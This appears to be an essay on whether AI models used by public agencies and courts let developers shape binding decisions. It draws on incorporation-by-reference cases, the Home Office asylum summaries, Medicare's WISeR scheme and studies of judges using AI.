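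The borrower also has to know that it is borrowing. Lazyland's legislature chose a particular law deliberately, whereas the agency wanted software to summarise files and may not know that a standard about changed dates came with it. The claimant's case is weaker than the Lazylanders' in one respect, because no rule of the agency's gives that standard legal force. If even a binding foreign law gives nobody a vote, a tendency in software would seem to give less of a claim to one. But the agency's ignorance would also undermine the reply that it can simply stop borrowing, since it cannot repeal a standard that it does not know it has adopted. It is also a stretch to say that it adopted such a standard voluntarily.

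### The most recent edition

Private technical standards resemble a developer's norms more closely than a foreign traffic code does, because private bodies write them for other people to use. A government can adopt such a standard as it stands on a certain date, or along with any changes its author makes later. A dispute in Pennsylvania about disability payments shows how much this difference can matter.

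Mary Ann Protz injured her knee at work in 2007, and her employer, a school district, began paying her total disability benefits. A 1996 state law let employers have a doctor rate a worker's impairment as a percentage, using "the most recent edition" of a guide published by the American Medical Association (AMA), a private organisation. In 2011 a doctor using the sixth edition rated Protz at 10%. Because this was less than 50%, a workers' compensation judge changed her status from total to partial disability, which limited further payments to 500 weeks.

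In *Protz v. Workers' Compensation Appeal Board* (2017), a majority of the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania held that the law was unconstitutional because it handed legislative power to the AMA. The fourth edition of the AMA's guide was current when the legislature passed the law. The AMA had since issued two more, and each took effect in Pennsylvania without any decision by the legislature. The AMA could have written a formula that put almost every claimant above 50%, or almost none, and it could have revised the guide every ten weeks. The law gave it no policy to follow and did not require it to hold hearings or accept public comments. Doctors could not check the AMA's power, because the law obliged them to follow the guide. The court had no reason to suspect the AMA of misusing its position, but held that good behaviour could not make the law constitutional.

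The same judgment allows the legislature to adopt a standard that already exists. The legislature did this in October 2018 by naming the second printing of the sixth edition, from April 2009. A borrower can keep the author's formula and still change what follows from it, as the legislature did by lowering the threshold for total disability to 35%. A worker rated at 40% would have been partially disabled under the old law but is totally disabled under the new one, although the AMA's method is the same.

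A federation of trade unions challenged the new law and lost. In *Pennsylvania AFL-CIO v. Commonwealth of Pennsylvania*, Judge Cohn Jubelirer (2019) held that a legislature does not delegate anything when it adopts an existing standard as its own. Claimants have continued to object. Sherri Connelly, who injured her wrist at work in 1994, argued that a fixed edition may become obsolete. In *Connelly v. Keystone Home Health Service*, Judge McCullough (2026) rejected her argument in August and noted that the court had already refused to reopen the question in dozens of cases.

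Lazyland's law is the kind that the Pennsylvania court struck down. It must adopt the Traffic Law together with every later change, since the new speed limit applied in Lazyland. The court treated this kind of adoption as a transfer of lawmaking power, while Andrić regards it as a harmless referral. Justice Baer (2017), who dissented in *Protz*, took a view closer to Andrić's. He argued that the law delegated nothing to the AMA and only declared which standard doctors should use, and that the legislature had made its policy choice when it decided that they should use up-to-date medicine. Baer relied on a 1996 New Mexico decision that upheld the same wording on the ground that legislators cannot be expected to write standards for physical impairment themselves.

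The majority replied that if deciding to adopt whatever someone else writes counted as making policy, the ban on delegating lawmaking would mean nothing. It also doubted that the guide was purely a collection of medical knowledge, and cited a law review article that found difficult value judgments in every scheme of this kind. The majority seems right about who controlled the formula. The AMA could change the outcome of a claim in Pennsylvania by publishing a book, whether or not it wished to govern injured workers.

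The remedy, however, was the one Andrić recommends. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania struck down the legislature's borrowing of the AMA's guide and left the AMA free to write the guide as it liked. The court doubted that the AMA would follow any single legislature's instructions, since 44 states either required or recommended the guide. The ruling gave injured workers no say in the next edition, but it made the legislature decide for itself which edition to use, and the legislature then chose the AMA's guide again.

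Legal systems differ on whether later revisions of a borrowed rule are binding. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Incorporation by Reference* (2018) limits American federal agencies to the edition approved for incorporation and excludes later revisions. An agency that wants a newer edition must publish a notice and amend its rule. The document must also be reasonably available to the people it affects.

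Canada's *Incorporation by Reference in Regulations Act*, passed in 2015, generally lets regulators adopt either one dated version of a document or the document "as it is amended from time to time". A committee of the Canadian Parliament calls the second method "rolling" incorporation, because later changes automatically become part of the regulation. According to the committee, the traditional objection is that a body given power to make regulations may not pass it on without clear legal permission, since this would override Parliament's choice of who should make them. The 2015 Act gives that permission, but the document's author can still change people's obligations without asking anyone.

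### Pinned and updated models

An agency faces a similar choice when it adopts a model. If the developer and vendor allow it, the agency can pin the model, which means using one version until it decides to change. Or it can let the product update to each new version as the developer releases it.

Suppose the agency accepts automatic updates. In March, a man whose file contains two onset dates gets a summary that mentions his doctor's explanation, and an officer allows his claim. In April, the developer releases a version that is stricter about inconsistencies. A woman with an equivalent file gets a summary that leaves the explanation out, and the same officer refuses her claim. The developer changed the result without anyone at the agency changing a rule or instruction, just as the AMA could by issuing a new edition. Of all the ways an agency might use a model, accepting automatic updates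 gives claimants the strongest grounds for saying that the developer has power over them.

Pinning a version takes that continuing power away. The developer still shaped the version in use, but it can no longer alter the standard while claims are waiting. The agency becomes responsible for keeping that version, with its faults. The drawback is the one Connelly complained of. If the developer corrects the problem with changed dates in the next version, claimants at an agency that pinned the old one will keep losing because of that problem.

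A pinned model is also harder to examine than a printed guide. Pennsylvania's legislators could read the sixth edition before they adopted it, and an injured worker's lawyer can read it now. The doctor who examined Connelly decided that one of its tables did not capture the extent of her injury and used another part of the guide, which gave a higher rating. Nobody can look up a model's norms this way, so the agency can only test the model, and it may not think to test how the model treats changed dates. The agency could therefore pin a version and still adopt its standards "sight unseen", as the Pennsylvania court said the legislature had done with later editions.

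Pinning the model to one version does not keep everything around it constant. The vendor can rewrite its prompt, and the developer may add instructions that the vendor cannot see. The developer can also withdraw an old version from service, whereas an old edition of a book remains available.

Chief Justice Saylor (2017), who agreed with the majority in *Protz*, thought its objection held at least where there was no continuing legislative or administrative review. That suggests a middle course for models. Before accepting an update, the agency could run the new version on several hundred old files, compare the summaries with the previous ones, and have a named official approve or reject the differences. The agency would then benefit from corrections and would largely have chosen the standards it applied. But this takes staff who can run the tests and another supplier to turn to if the results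 are bad. Without them, the agency has little practical freedom to stop borrowing, and Andrić's argument depends on that freedom.

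## Public agencies: using a tool or handing over power

An agency that borrows someone else's standard can still apply it to every case itself. If the agency lets another party apply the standard, the claimant has a new reason to ask who decided her case. An agency delegates when it gives another party the power to decide, within limits it sets. Delegation gives that party a job and usually a duty to do it properly, whereas a norm of referral only points to someone's rules.

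### What an agency can give up

To decide a disability claim, an agency has to choose what counts as a credible account and apply that criterion to the claimant's file. It also needs a way to check both steps for errors. It can give up one of these powers and keep the others. Pennsylvania gave up the choice of criteria when it told doctors to use whatever edition of the American Medical Association's guide came next. An agency that sends claimants to an outside doctor and accepts the doctor's findings keeps its criteria but lets the doctor apply them. It can still check the work if it has access to the doctor's notes and can order a second examination.

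The most serious thing an agency can lose is the ability to check the other party's work, because without it the agency can't tell whether that party is keeping within its limits. An officer who adds up someone's income on a calculator gives up nothing, since anyone can redo the sum. In the claimant's case, the agency in practice handed over the selection of facts, probably without meaning to delegate anything, and could check that selection only by reading the ninety pages. This is easy to miss because the agency chose the criterion and its own officer signed the refusal.

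### Home-care hours in Arkansas

Agencies let software decide claims long before language models existed. In 2016 Arkansas began using an algorithm instead of nurses' judgment to set how many hours of home care it would pay for. The algorithm took the answers to a long questionnaire, sorted people into groups by need and gave each group a number of weekly hours. Tammy Dobbs, who has cerebral palsy, went from 56 hours a week to 32, although her condition had not improved.

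Legal-aid lawyers sued, and the litigation revealed that the software did not properly account for cerebral palsy. In 2018 a state judge stopped the state from using the system because officials had not given the public proper notice before adopting it.

Researchers had devised the method of grouping people, and a software company had turned it into code, with mistakes. But the state had chosen the method for this programme and set the hours for each group. Somebody usually wrote the rules of older benefits software for the agency's purpose in this way, and a lawyer who obtained them could find the rule that had cut a client's hours. But the claimant's lawyer could obtain every instruction the agency and vendor gave the model and still find nothing about changed dates.

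### Cordelli's case against private rule

The philosopher Chiara Cordelli (2020) argues in *The Privatized State* that a government may not hand certain powers to private parties, even if a democratic legislature approves. She starts from Kant's idea that people are free when their rights do not depend on any particular person's will. Somebody has to settle what those rights are, and if a neighbour or a company does it, everyone else is subject to that party's private judgment, however wise. A state avoids this only if the people who decide act in everyone's name. This requirement covers officials as well as legislators, because statutes leave officials so much discretion.

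Volokh's (2026) critical review, *What's (Fundamentally) Wrong with Privatization?*, sets out Cordelli's argument in detail. In Cordelli's view, someone who acts in the public's name needs permission, and must also act for reasons that suit a public role and interpret the task as the public would. Cordelli's example is WorkOpts, a company that states hired to deliver welfare services. Its contracts required it to serve 1,200 people a year and place at least 10% of them in jobs. Its parent company also demanded an 8% profit, and caseworkers ended up with drastically less time for each person. The managers met the terms of the contract, but they decided how to treat people partly on the basis of profit, which no public official may do.

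Cordelli also worries about the scale of outsourcing. A government that outsources its work loses the staff who understand it, and eventually has to outsource the supervision too. Past some point, the people are giving up self-rule. Cordelli thinks they have no power to do that, so their authorisation does not count.

In a 2024 reply to critics, also called *The Privatized State*, Cordelli considers a government that hires twenty firms to assess benefit claims and lets applicants choose among them. Applicants might then be able to escape a bad firm, but their eligibility would still depend on a private will. If this is right, a good supply of differently aligned models, which Steingrüber and Baum thought might remove the coercion of users, would not end this dependence for people claiming a public benefit.

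Volokh replies that a government can write any safeguards it wants into the contract, including public participation, transparency and a duty of loyalty. If no company accepts the terms, the government can do the work itself. Volokh imagines a company called Rent-a-Bureaucrat that trains civil servants cheaply and lends them to agencies at a profit. They wear the agency's uniform, follow its orders and have the usual job protection. It is hard to see what the public has lost. Cordelli answers that contractors bound this tightly are no longer private in the sense that matters. Volokh responds that Cordelli's argument is then not against privatisation as most people understand the word.

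Volokh also thinks Cordelli compares real companies with ideal officials. Some public employees are lazy, and some enjoy having power over applicants. *Bureaucratic discretion, legitimacy, and substantive justice*, another review of Cordelli's book, likewise argues that public bureaucracies and private contractors face similar challenges to their legitimacy.

Volokh seems right that private ownership is not what matters most. It is more useful to ask whether a contractor works for the agency's reasons and whether the agency would notice if the contractor stopped doing so. But Volokh is too optimistic that the agency would notice. Volokh argues that an agency can supervise work it could not do, just as someone who cannot paint can tell whether house painters have done a good job. A summary is harder to check, because the only sure way to find an omission is to read the file, which is the work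 the agency bought the tool to avoid.

### What American law forbids

American constitutional law sets a much weaker limit on delegation to private parties. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Company* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a majority of coal producers and miners fix hours and wages for the rest of the industry. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Company v. Adkins*, it upheld a scheme in which producers proposed coal prices and a public commission could approve, reject or change them. Under the resulting rule, which lawyers call the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may help a public one but must remain subordinate to it.

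The Supreme Court applied the doctrine in June 2025 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. The case concerned a fund that subsidises telephone and internet services. A private non-profit company estimates how much the fund will need, and the Federal Communications Commission uses the estimate to set the charge that telecommunications companies pay. The challengers said the Commission simply accepted the company's figures. The Court upheld the arrangement by six votes to three, because the Commission makes the policies the company has to follow and has the final say over the company's estimates.

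An agency that uses a model can easily pass this test. Software has no legal authority, so a public official nearly always formally has the final say. The doctrine would apply to a statute that made a developer's credibility ratings binding on an agency, but not to an officer who signs a refusal after reading a summary that omits a letter from the file.

### Asylum interviews at the Home Office

The Home Office, the British ministry responsible for immigration, uses two tools built on OpenAI's model GPT-4o in its asylum casework. One summarises the transcript of a claimant's interview. The other answers officers' questions about conditions in claimants' home countries by searching the ministry's own policy notes. *Automating the hostile environment*, a web page by the British digital-rights group Open Rights Group, says that the Home Office developed both tools with a company called Methods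 Analytics. In this deployment chain, OpenAI is the developer, Methods Analytics is the vendor or something close to it, and the Home Office is the adopting institution.

All asylum decision-makers have had the search assistant since July 2025, according to Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* (October 2026). The summarising tool became available to all caseworkers in April 2026, almost two years after OpenAI released GPT-4o.

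Transcripts can run to fifty pages or more. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) found that officers in the pilots who had a summary reviewed a transcript 23 minutes faster on average than officers without one, a saving of 32%. This implies that they still spent about 49 minutes on each transcript, compared with about 72. Officers who had stopped reading transcripts would have saved far more time, so the result supports the Home Office's main defence, that the summary is an aid and replaces no part of the decision. However, the times come from the officers' own logs.

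Technical specialists checked each summary before any officer saw it, and removed 9% because they were inaccurate or missing information. The Home Office also reviewed a sample of decisions and found that their quality was similar with and without the tool. None of the eleven officers it interviewed thought that a summary had influenced their decision.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because it concerns only summaries that had passed the check. Officers' reports about themselves are not conclusive either, since people can follow a recommendation they think little of. Critics should also be careful with the evaluation's finding that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Only 26 people answered the survey, so this was about six officers.

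In live use, the Home Office no longer checks every summary. Open Rights Group, which wants a ban on AI in immigration decisions, reported in October that Home Office experts had checked just 0.3% of the summaries generated between April and July 2026. The error rate in these spot checks was higher than in the pilot. The group based its report on ministers' answers to two members of Parliament and on freedom-of-information requests.

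A small sample can be enough to estimate an error rate. Suppose the tool had produced 20,000 summaries and experts had checked 60 chosen at random. If they found five faulty ones, the true rate would probably lie between 3% and 18%, which is imprecise but still useful to a manager. The check would not help a claimant whose faulty summary was among the other 19,940. At the pilot's rate of 9%, there would be about 1,800 such claimants, and only their own officers could catch the mistakes.

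Officers in the pilot got little help with checking the summaries. The summaries did not cite the parts of the transcript they drew on, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. Some officers said the lack of references reduced the time they saved. The search assistant is easier to check because it gives references, and the Home Office says officers must read the full policy note before they rely on it.

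Claimants could catch mistakes themselves, since they know what they said, but Open Rights Group reports that the Home Office still does not tell them when it uses AI to summarise their cases. The group also commissioned a *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), which concluded that the Home Office's use of the tools is likely to be unlawful. One concern was that claimants may have no chance to correct inaccurate summaries of their personal data.

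The Home Office minister Alex Norris defended the tools in a written answer of 28 April 2026, reproduced on the website Parallel Parliament under the title *Asylum*. He said that both tools had undergone user testing and an evaluation, and that caseworkers had received training on the search assistant and could report problems to a dedicated inbox. The Home Office also logs every question officers ask the search assistant so it can audit them later. These measures would help when an officer notices a wrong answer, but much less when a tool leaves something out.

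### Whose norms choose the facts

The state sets the legal test for asylum, and neither OpenAI nor Methods Analytics can change it. A refugee must have a well-founded fear of persecution for one of the reasons in the Refugee Convention, such as political opinion.

Suppose a man spends most of his interview describing how a militia threatened his family, and mentions near the end that he used to print leaflets for an opposition party. The summary describes the threats in detail but omits the leaflets. On their own, the threats might look like general violence, but the leaflets could connect them to his politics and so to the Convention. An officer who relied on the summary could apply the law correctly but to incomplete facts.

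The model may treat leaflets as unimportant even if no one wrote a rule saying so. If the prompt's author asked for a short account of the main events, the model's training would have determined which events it treated as main ones. The state's norm would then set what the facts must show, the prompt's author would set how long the account can be, and the developer's training would influence which facts it includes.

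Outsiders cannot work out the size of each contribution, because the Home Office refuses to publish the prompts. They would need those prompts to repeat the summaries with another developer's model. In a January 2026 policy paper with the same title as the web page, Open Rights Group adds that nothing guarantees the prompts stay the same from case to case.

The Home Office has kept its criteria and its officers' formal power to decide. It has given up part of the selection of facts and, since the pilot, most of its checks on that selection. How far this amounts to delegation depends on whether officers still read the transcripts as carefully as they seem to have in the pilot. An officer with fifty pages to read and a growing queue has an obvious reason to read less carefully, and claimants, who mostly cannot vote in British elections, have little power to insist on a careful reading.

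### Refusals that earn money

Medicare, the American public health insurance scheme mainly for people over 65, has handed over decisions much more openly. The Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model (WISeR), which is a trial scheme and not an AI model, began in six states in January 2026 and is due to run until the end of 2031. In its first year it covers 13 services that the government considers prone to waste or fraud, such as electrical nerve stimulators.

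The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has assigned a private technology company to each state. A doctor can ask the company for approval before treating a patient, or treat the patient first and let the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The company uses AI in its assessment. If it approves a request, Medicare will normally pay. If it refuses and the doctor treats the patient anyway, the regional contractor that processes Medicare's bills must reject the claim, though the doctor or patient can appeal.

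In May 2026, *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act* (2026), a decision by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), concluded that CMS should have submitted the scheme to Congress before starting it, partly because the scheme "effectively transfers decision-making authority" to the companies. The health department argued that the scheme changes none of the rules on what Medicare covers. GAO agreed, but said that changing who applies the rules and how the government pays for that work could still change the result.

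The regional contractors are private insurers too, so GAO was describing a transfer from one set of private companies to another. The WISeR companies differ mainly in their use of AI and in how they are paid. CMS reimburses the regional contractors for the cost of their reviews, but it pays the WISeR companies a share of what Medicare saves when they refuse a request or claim. That share can reach 20%, according to a statement by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, in Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration*.

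CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology* lists several features meant to discourage wrong refusals. A licensed clinician must review every refusal, though software can approve a request on its own. Doctors can resubmit a request as often as they like, at the company's expense. The company gets at most one payment per patient for each service, and nothing if a refusal is overturned. CMS also audits decisions, reduces payments for inaccuracy or lateness, and can remove a company from the scheme.

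How well this works depends on how many doctors and patients challenge refusals. Suppose a procedure costs Medicare $5,000 and the company's share is 10%, ignoring a further discount that CMS applies. The company earns $500 for each refusal that stands and nothing for an approval. Records that EFF obtained by suing CMS show that poor quality scores reduce the payment by only 5% to 10%, so the company would still receive at least $450. If it wrongly refused 100 requests and doctors got 30 of them reversed, it would earn at least $31,500 from the other 70, before review costs. The threat of an audit that ends the contract is a stronger deterrent, if CMS can recognise wrong refusals.

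The same records show that two companies refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix, refused more than it approved. CMS chose these services because it thought doctors overused them, so a high refusal rate does not prove that the refusals were wrong. The evidence of delay is firmer, because companies were meant to answer within three days and one request went unanswered for 83 days. Another company, Innovaccer, told CMS shortly before the launch that its software was unfinished and that it would approve every request until the software was ready.

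In October, Cohen and Guariglia (2026) released more than 800 further pages in *New Records Obtained by EFF Expose More Problems with Medicare's AI Experiment*. Hanson reports in a Newsweek article, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, that the pages include letters in which CMS challenged four of the six companies. CMS told one company that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, and told Virtix that its "denial patterns" raised questions. Two companies replied that they had fixed most or all of the problems, which they blamed largely on a hurried start. Hanson notes that the letters do not show that any patient lost necessary care.

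The letters are evidence that CMS can supervise the companies to some extent. But most of the problems it caught, such as a late answer or a missing letter, were visible from outside. Somebody has to read the patient's records to find out whether a refusal was medically wrong. CMS says its auditors will do this, and points to the clinicians who review each refusal. The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026) reports EFF's doubts about whether those clinicians have enough time and authority to overrule the software.

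WISeR would probably survive a challenge under the private nondelegation doctrine, because CMS sets the criteria, can dismiss the companies and leaves patients their usual appeals. The companies' pay is more open to challenge. In *Schweiker v. McClure* (1982), the Supreme Court let private insurers appoint the officers who heard certain disputes about Medicare claims, partly because the insurers paid claims with federal money and so gained nothing by refusing them. The WISeR companies do gain from refusals, but *McClure* concerned hearings rather than first decisions, so it does not settle the point. The payment scheme also closely fits Cordelli's complaint about WorkOpts.

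WISeR mostly applies norms set by the state and the vendors. Medicare's published rules set out when it covers a treatment, and the companies decide how strictly to read a patient's notes against them. CMS gave the companies this power, so WISeR is a much clearer case of delegation than the Home Office's summaries. The model developer's influence is harder to identify. EFF says the public knows little about the companies' AI systems, and some may not use a general-purpose model at all. GPT-4o produces the Home Office's summaries, so OpenAI's training probably has more influence there, even though the Home Office has not given anyone outside it any power to decide.

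## Courts: judgments given in the public's name

If the disability claimant appeals the agency's refusal, a judge may decide whether she gets her allowance. Courts are the clearest example of a body that makes binding decisions. They act in the public's name, under an authority that Andrić traces through the legislature to the voters. The only uncertainty is what a model contributes when a judge uses one.

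### Reasons a judge can defend

Judges usually have to explain their decisions. The Canadian lawyer Kyla Lee (2026) explains in *What Happens If a Judge Used AI to Write the Decision* that the parties must be able to see why they won or lost, and an appeal court must be able to review the decision. Giving reasons also lets the parties dispute them. If a judge writes that a claimant is not credible because her dates conflict, her lawyer can point to a doctor's letter that explains the conflict.

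*Generative Misinterpretation* (2026) argues that people mostly accept judges' opinions as legitimate because the opinions work forward, in a principled way, from legal sources to a persuasive conclusion. A fluent text does not show that anyone reasoned in this way. A judge can still make the reasoning in a model's draft the court's own by reading the file, checking each step and being able to defend the draft to an appeal court. But if the judge signs it because it looks competent, and could not explain why a doctor's letter makes no difference to the case, the judge has adopted the result without the reasoning.

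The Supreme Court of Canada faced a similar problem in *Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital and Health Centre*, where the trial judge had copied large parts of the plaintiffs' written argument almost word for word. The Court held that copying does not automatically invalidate a judgment. Judges are presumed to have done their job unless a reasonable person would conclude that the judge did not think about the issues and decide them independently. Lee expects that a judgment written with AI would probably fail this test. That conclusion seems hasty, because the test concerns the judge's thinking, not who wrote the first draft. But using a model's draft is worse than copying a party's argument in one respect, because the parties normally never see what the model wrote, whereas the hospital could read the plaintiffs' argument and answer it.

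A model's draft still influences a judgment when the judge adopts its reasons. In a close case, a good lawyer can write convincing reasons for either side. If the model drafts a refusal, the judge may sincerely find it sound, even though they would have found a draft allowing the claim just as sound. Although the judgment is then fully the court's own, its outcome depended on which draft the model produced.

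### A risk score at sentencing

Courts, like agencies, used software to assess people before language models existed. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges in Wisconsin, and the report prepared for his sentencing contained high scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending from data about groups of offenders. The judge mentioned the scores among other factors and refused probation, according to Midpage's *State v. Eric L. Loomis*. Loomis argued that the use of the scores denied him due process. According to the opinion, available from California Courts (2024), he objected that the tool takes gender into account and that defendants cannot challenge its scientific validity because its method is a trade secret.

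The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against him unanimously in July 2016, but required that judges receive a warning that the method is secret, that nobody had validated it for Wisconsin, and that some studies question whether it wrongly rates Black offenders as higher risk. *Algorithms Can Be Used In Sentencing*, in Today's General Counsel, adds that a score may help decide who is eligible for a diversion programme or on what terms to grant probation, but cannot justify a longer or shorter sentence.

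In *Wisconsin vs. Loomis*, equivant, the company behind COMPAS, stresses that the score was not determinative, because the sentencing judge had explained that independent factors supported it. That explanation shows that the judge could have refused probation without the score, but not that he would have. The warnings may not help much either, since the hiring experiment with simulated recommendations showed that people can be swayed even by advice they think is poor.

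### Research and chronologies

Judges use AI mostly for legal research. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts* (2026), Jaitley, Linna and colleagues surveyed a random sample of 502 American federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. Just over 60% of respondents had used an AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22.4% used one weekly or daily. Thirty per cent used AI for legal research and 15.5% for reviewing documents. Even if the respondents were typical, the 60% figure has a margin of error of about nine points, and judges who would rather not discuss their AI use may not have replied. Respondents preferred products made for lawyers, such as Westlaw's, to general chatbots, so judges often get AI through a vendor rather than directly from its developer.

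In June 2025, Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion containing fabricated quotations. He withdrew it after lawyers in the case pointed out the errors. He later explained that a law student intern had used ChatGPT for research, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit AI Use After Rulings Are Flagged* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *Judges' AI Blunders Spark Debate on Technology Use in Courts* (2025) reports that he banned his staff from using AI for research and drafting.

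Invented quotations are fairly easy to catch because the losing side can look them up. Bias would be much harder to catch in a research tool that returned only real cases but tended to list those favouring public agencies first.

The same applies to summaries of the facts. Xavier Rodriguez, a federal judge in Texas who co-wrote the survey, uses AI to compile chronologies that would take a law clerk up to an hour. He told the *Washington Post* that AI is "just an extra set of eyes" (quoted in Althouse 2026). But a chronology can mislead by leaving things out, as the claimant's summary did.

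### Asking a model what a word means

In *Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (2024), federal appeals judge Kevin Newsom asked a model whether installing an in-ground trampoline counted as "landscaping" under an insurance policy. He found the answer helpful, but it did not decide the appeal, as bankruptcy judge Cynthia Norton points out in a published conversation with Rapoport. Newsom joined the court's opinion in full. He wrote separately to disclose that he had used the model and to make what he called a modest proposal about how courts interpret words, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge Suggests Courts Should Consider Using "AI-Powered Large Language Models"*.

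Supporters hope that models will give judges evidence of how ordinary people use words, and so leave less room for judges' own preferences. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence*, think models won't do this. A judge still has to choose a model, phrase the question and decide how much the answer should count. If the judge discloses all this, as Newsom did, the parties and other judges can at least try different wording and see whether the answer changes.

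### Drafting a judgment or an award

Some judges also use models to write. Colin Birss, a judge of the English Court of Appeal, described using generative AI in drafting judgments as early as September 2023, according to Avery (2026). In *AI-Judicial Simulation*, Akdemir, Lim and colleagues (2026) use the term "simulated judgment" for an opinion that a model helps to produce while the judge keeps ultimate control over the reasoning and responsibility for the decision.

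That control can fail. On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in public schools. His law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity to help prepare the order, which contained false information. Wingate withdrew it after the parties noticed the errors, according to ABA Journal's *2 federal judges reveal AI use by staff members*. Reuters' *Two federal judges say use of AI led to errors* (2025) reports that he and Neals both said their orders had skipped their chambers' usual review. If so, Wingate had not properly adopted the reasons in his own order. The order still stopped the state from applying its law, because a judge's order is binding even if the judge has not thought it through.

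The largest test of AI in courts so far had more encouraging results. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani trial judges to three groups. Two groups received an assistant called JudgeGPT, one with training on how to use it and the other with general training on technology and law. The third received only the general training. Judges trained to use JudgeGPT used it about four times as much as those who received it with general training. At the typical level of exposure, districts where judges had JudgeGPT and were trained to use it resolved an estimated 6.3% more cases a year, and appeals fell slightly.

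Opinions by judges with access to the assistant contained more text that a classifier identified as AI-written. Mehmood and colleagues found little change in how the opinions treated gender or religion, and the quality of the opinions did not seem to suffer. These results are reassuring for a court system with fewer than two judges per 100,000 people. But neither appeal rates nor the wording of opinions would show whether the assistant had made judges stricter about precedent, since a losing party cannot easily tell that another draft would have favoured them.

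A model already drafts whole decisions in private arbitration. The American Arbitration Association offers an AI arbitrator for two-party construction disputes that need no live witnesses. Faegre Drinker's *Use of AI in Arbitral Institutions* says the association trained it on arbitrators' reasoning in more than 1,500 of its own cases. The system summarises each side's submissions, the parties check the summaries, and the system then analyses the issues and drafts an award. A human arbitrator, who can comment on the analysis, revises and issues the award, according to the association's *AI Arbitrator*.

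This procedure meets two of the claimant's complaints. Before anyone relied on the summary, she could have seen it and added the doctor's letter. Nobody would have applied the model to her case without her agreement either, because both parties must choose the service, as Troutman Pepper Locke's *The AI Arbitrator* explains. In that respect the parties are much like Andrić's Lazylanders, who chose to borrow their rules. A public court that required everyone to use the same system could not justify doing so by the parties' agreement.

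### What official guidance allows

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) says that AI will "support but not replace" judicial decision-making in England and Wales, subject to strict safeguards and testing. Birss, now president of a division of the High Court, issued the statement in October, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*.

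Quebec's courts give judges more specific guidance on AI. They adopted joint guidelines this year after the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a judge had used AI to write a judgment that cited fictional cases. Lee reports that judges may use AI to correct, rephrase or translate text they have already written, and to find information in a specified set of sources. They may not use it to assess evidence or credibility, decide the outcome or draft the reasons. In Canadian Lawyer's *Quebec's judicial AI guidelines tell judges only what not to do* (2026), the lawyer Dmitry Shniger complains that the guidelines do not teach judges to use AI properly.

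Quebec's distinction between finding information and assessing it is sensible but hard to maintain. A judge there could apparently use a tool to find everything in the claimant's file about when her illness began. If the tool returned the two dates but missed the letter, it would affect the judge's view of her credibility, even though no one had used it to assess that.

In the United States, AI use in chambers depends largely on the individual judge. Jaitley and colleagues found that about a third of judges allow it, 20.4% formally prohibit it, 17.6% discourage it and 24.1% have no official policy. In February, a federal appeals court warned that the public must not perceive judges as outsourcing their judgment to AI. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Fifth Circuit Comments on District Judge's Discussion of Using AI* (2026) reproduces the passage. But appearances are a poor guide to whether they do,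 because a judge who describes using AI in an interview, as the judge in that case had, invites more suspicion than one who uses it and says nothing.

### Models and judges on the same case

In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave OpenAI's GPT-4o an appeal in a war crimes case that other researchers had already given to 31 American federal judges and to law students. Versions of the case varied in whether they portrayed the defendant sympathetically and whether the lower court had followed precedent. Sympathy influenced the judges, while precedent strongly influenced GPT-4o and the students. GPT-4o followed precedent in over 90% of cases and the students in 85%, according to Tech.co's *Study*. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make GPT-4o decide more like a judge, but none worked.

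They infer that GPT-4o was the worse judge because it decided the case as the students did, and they regard judges' willingness to depart from rules as a strength. The experiment offers little support for this. Only about eight judges read each version of the case, and the details that made the defendant sympathetic had no legal relevance. Someone who believes courts should treat likeable and unlikeable defendants alike will think the students and GPT-4o did better than the judges.

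In a later experiment, Posner and Saran gave GPT-5 and 61 federal judges a dispute over a car accident and asked them which jurisdiction's law applied. Lawtee reports in *Has the AI Inflection Point Arrived for the Legal Industry?* that GPT-5 was right every time. The judges were inconsistent and sometimes made factual or legal mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*.

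The broadest comparison, *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026), compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, in six experiments with about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against what seemed just in the circumstances, whereas the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking the models to consider sympathy or predict what a judge would decide made them a little less rigid.

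This suggests that a model's developer and whoever writes its prompt can share responsibility for its leaning. The prompt writer, perhaps the vendor or the court, can choose between strict law and open-ended justice. But the prompt could not make these models weigh the two as people do, and that limit came from the developers. All these models are now old, and a developer could train a newer one to strike a balance, but the developer would then have to decide what the balance should be.

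### One leaning in many courtrooms

Suppose a statute lets landlords evict tenants who pay late three times, and a tenant's third late payment fell in a week she spent in hospital. Of 100 judges working without a model, 60 would evict her and 40 would find a lawful ground for giving her more time. If all 100 instead started from a model's draft that ordered eviction and gave the hospital stay no weight, and half of the 40 adopted it, 80 would evict her. Her chance of keeping her home would fall from 40% to 20%, although neither the legislature nor an appeal court had changed the law.

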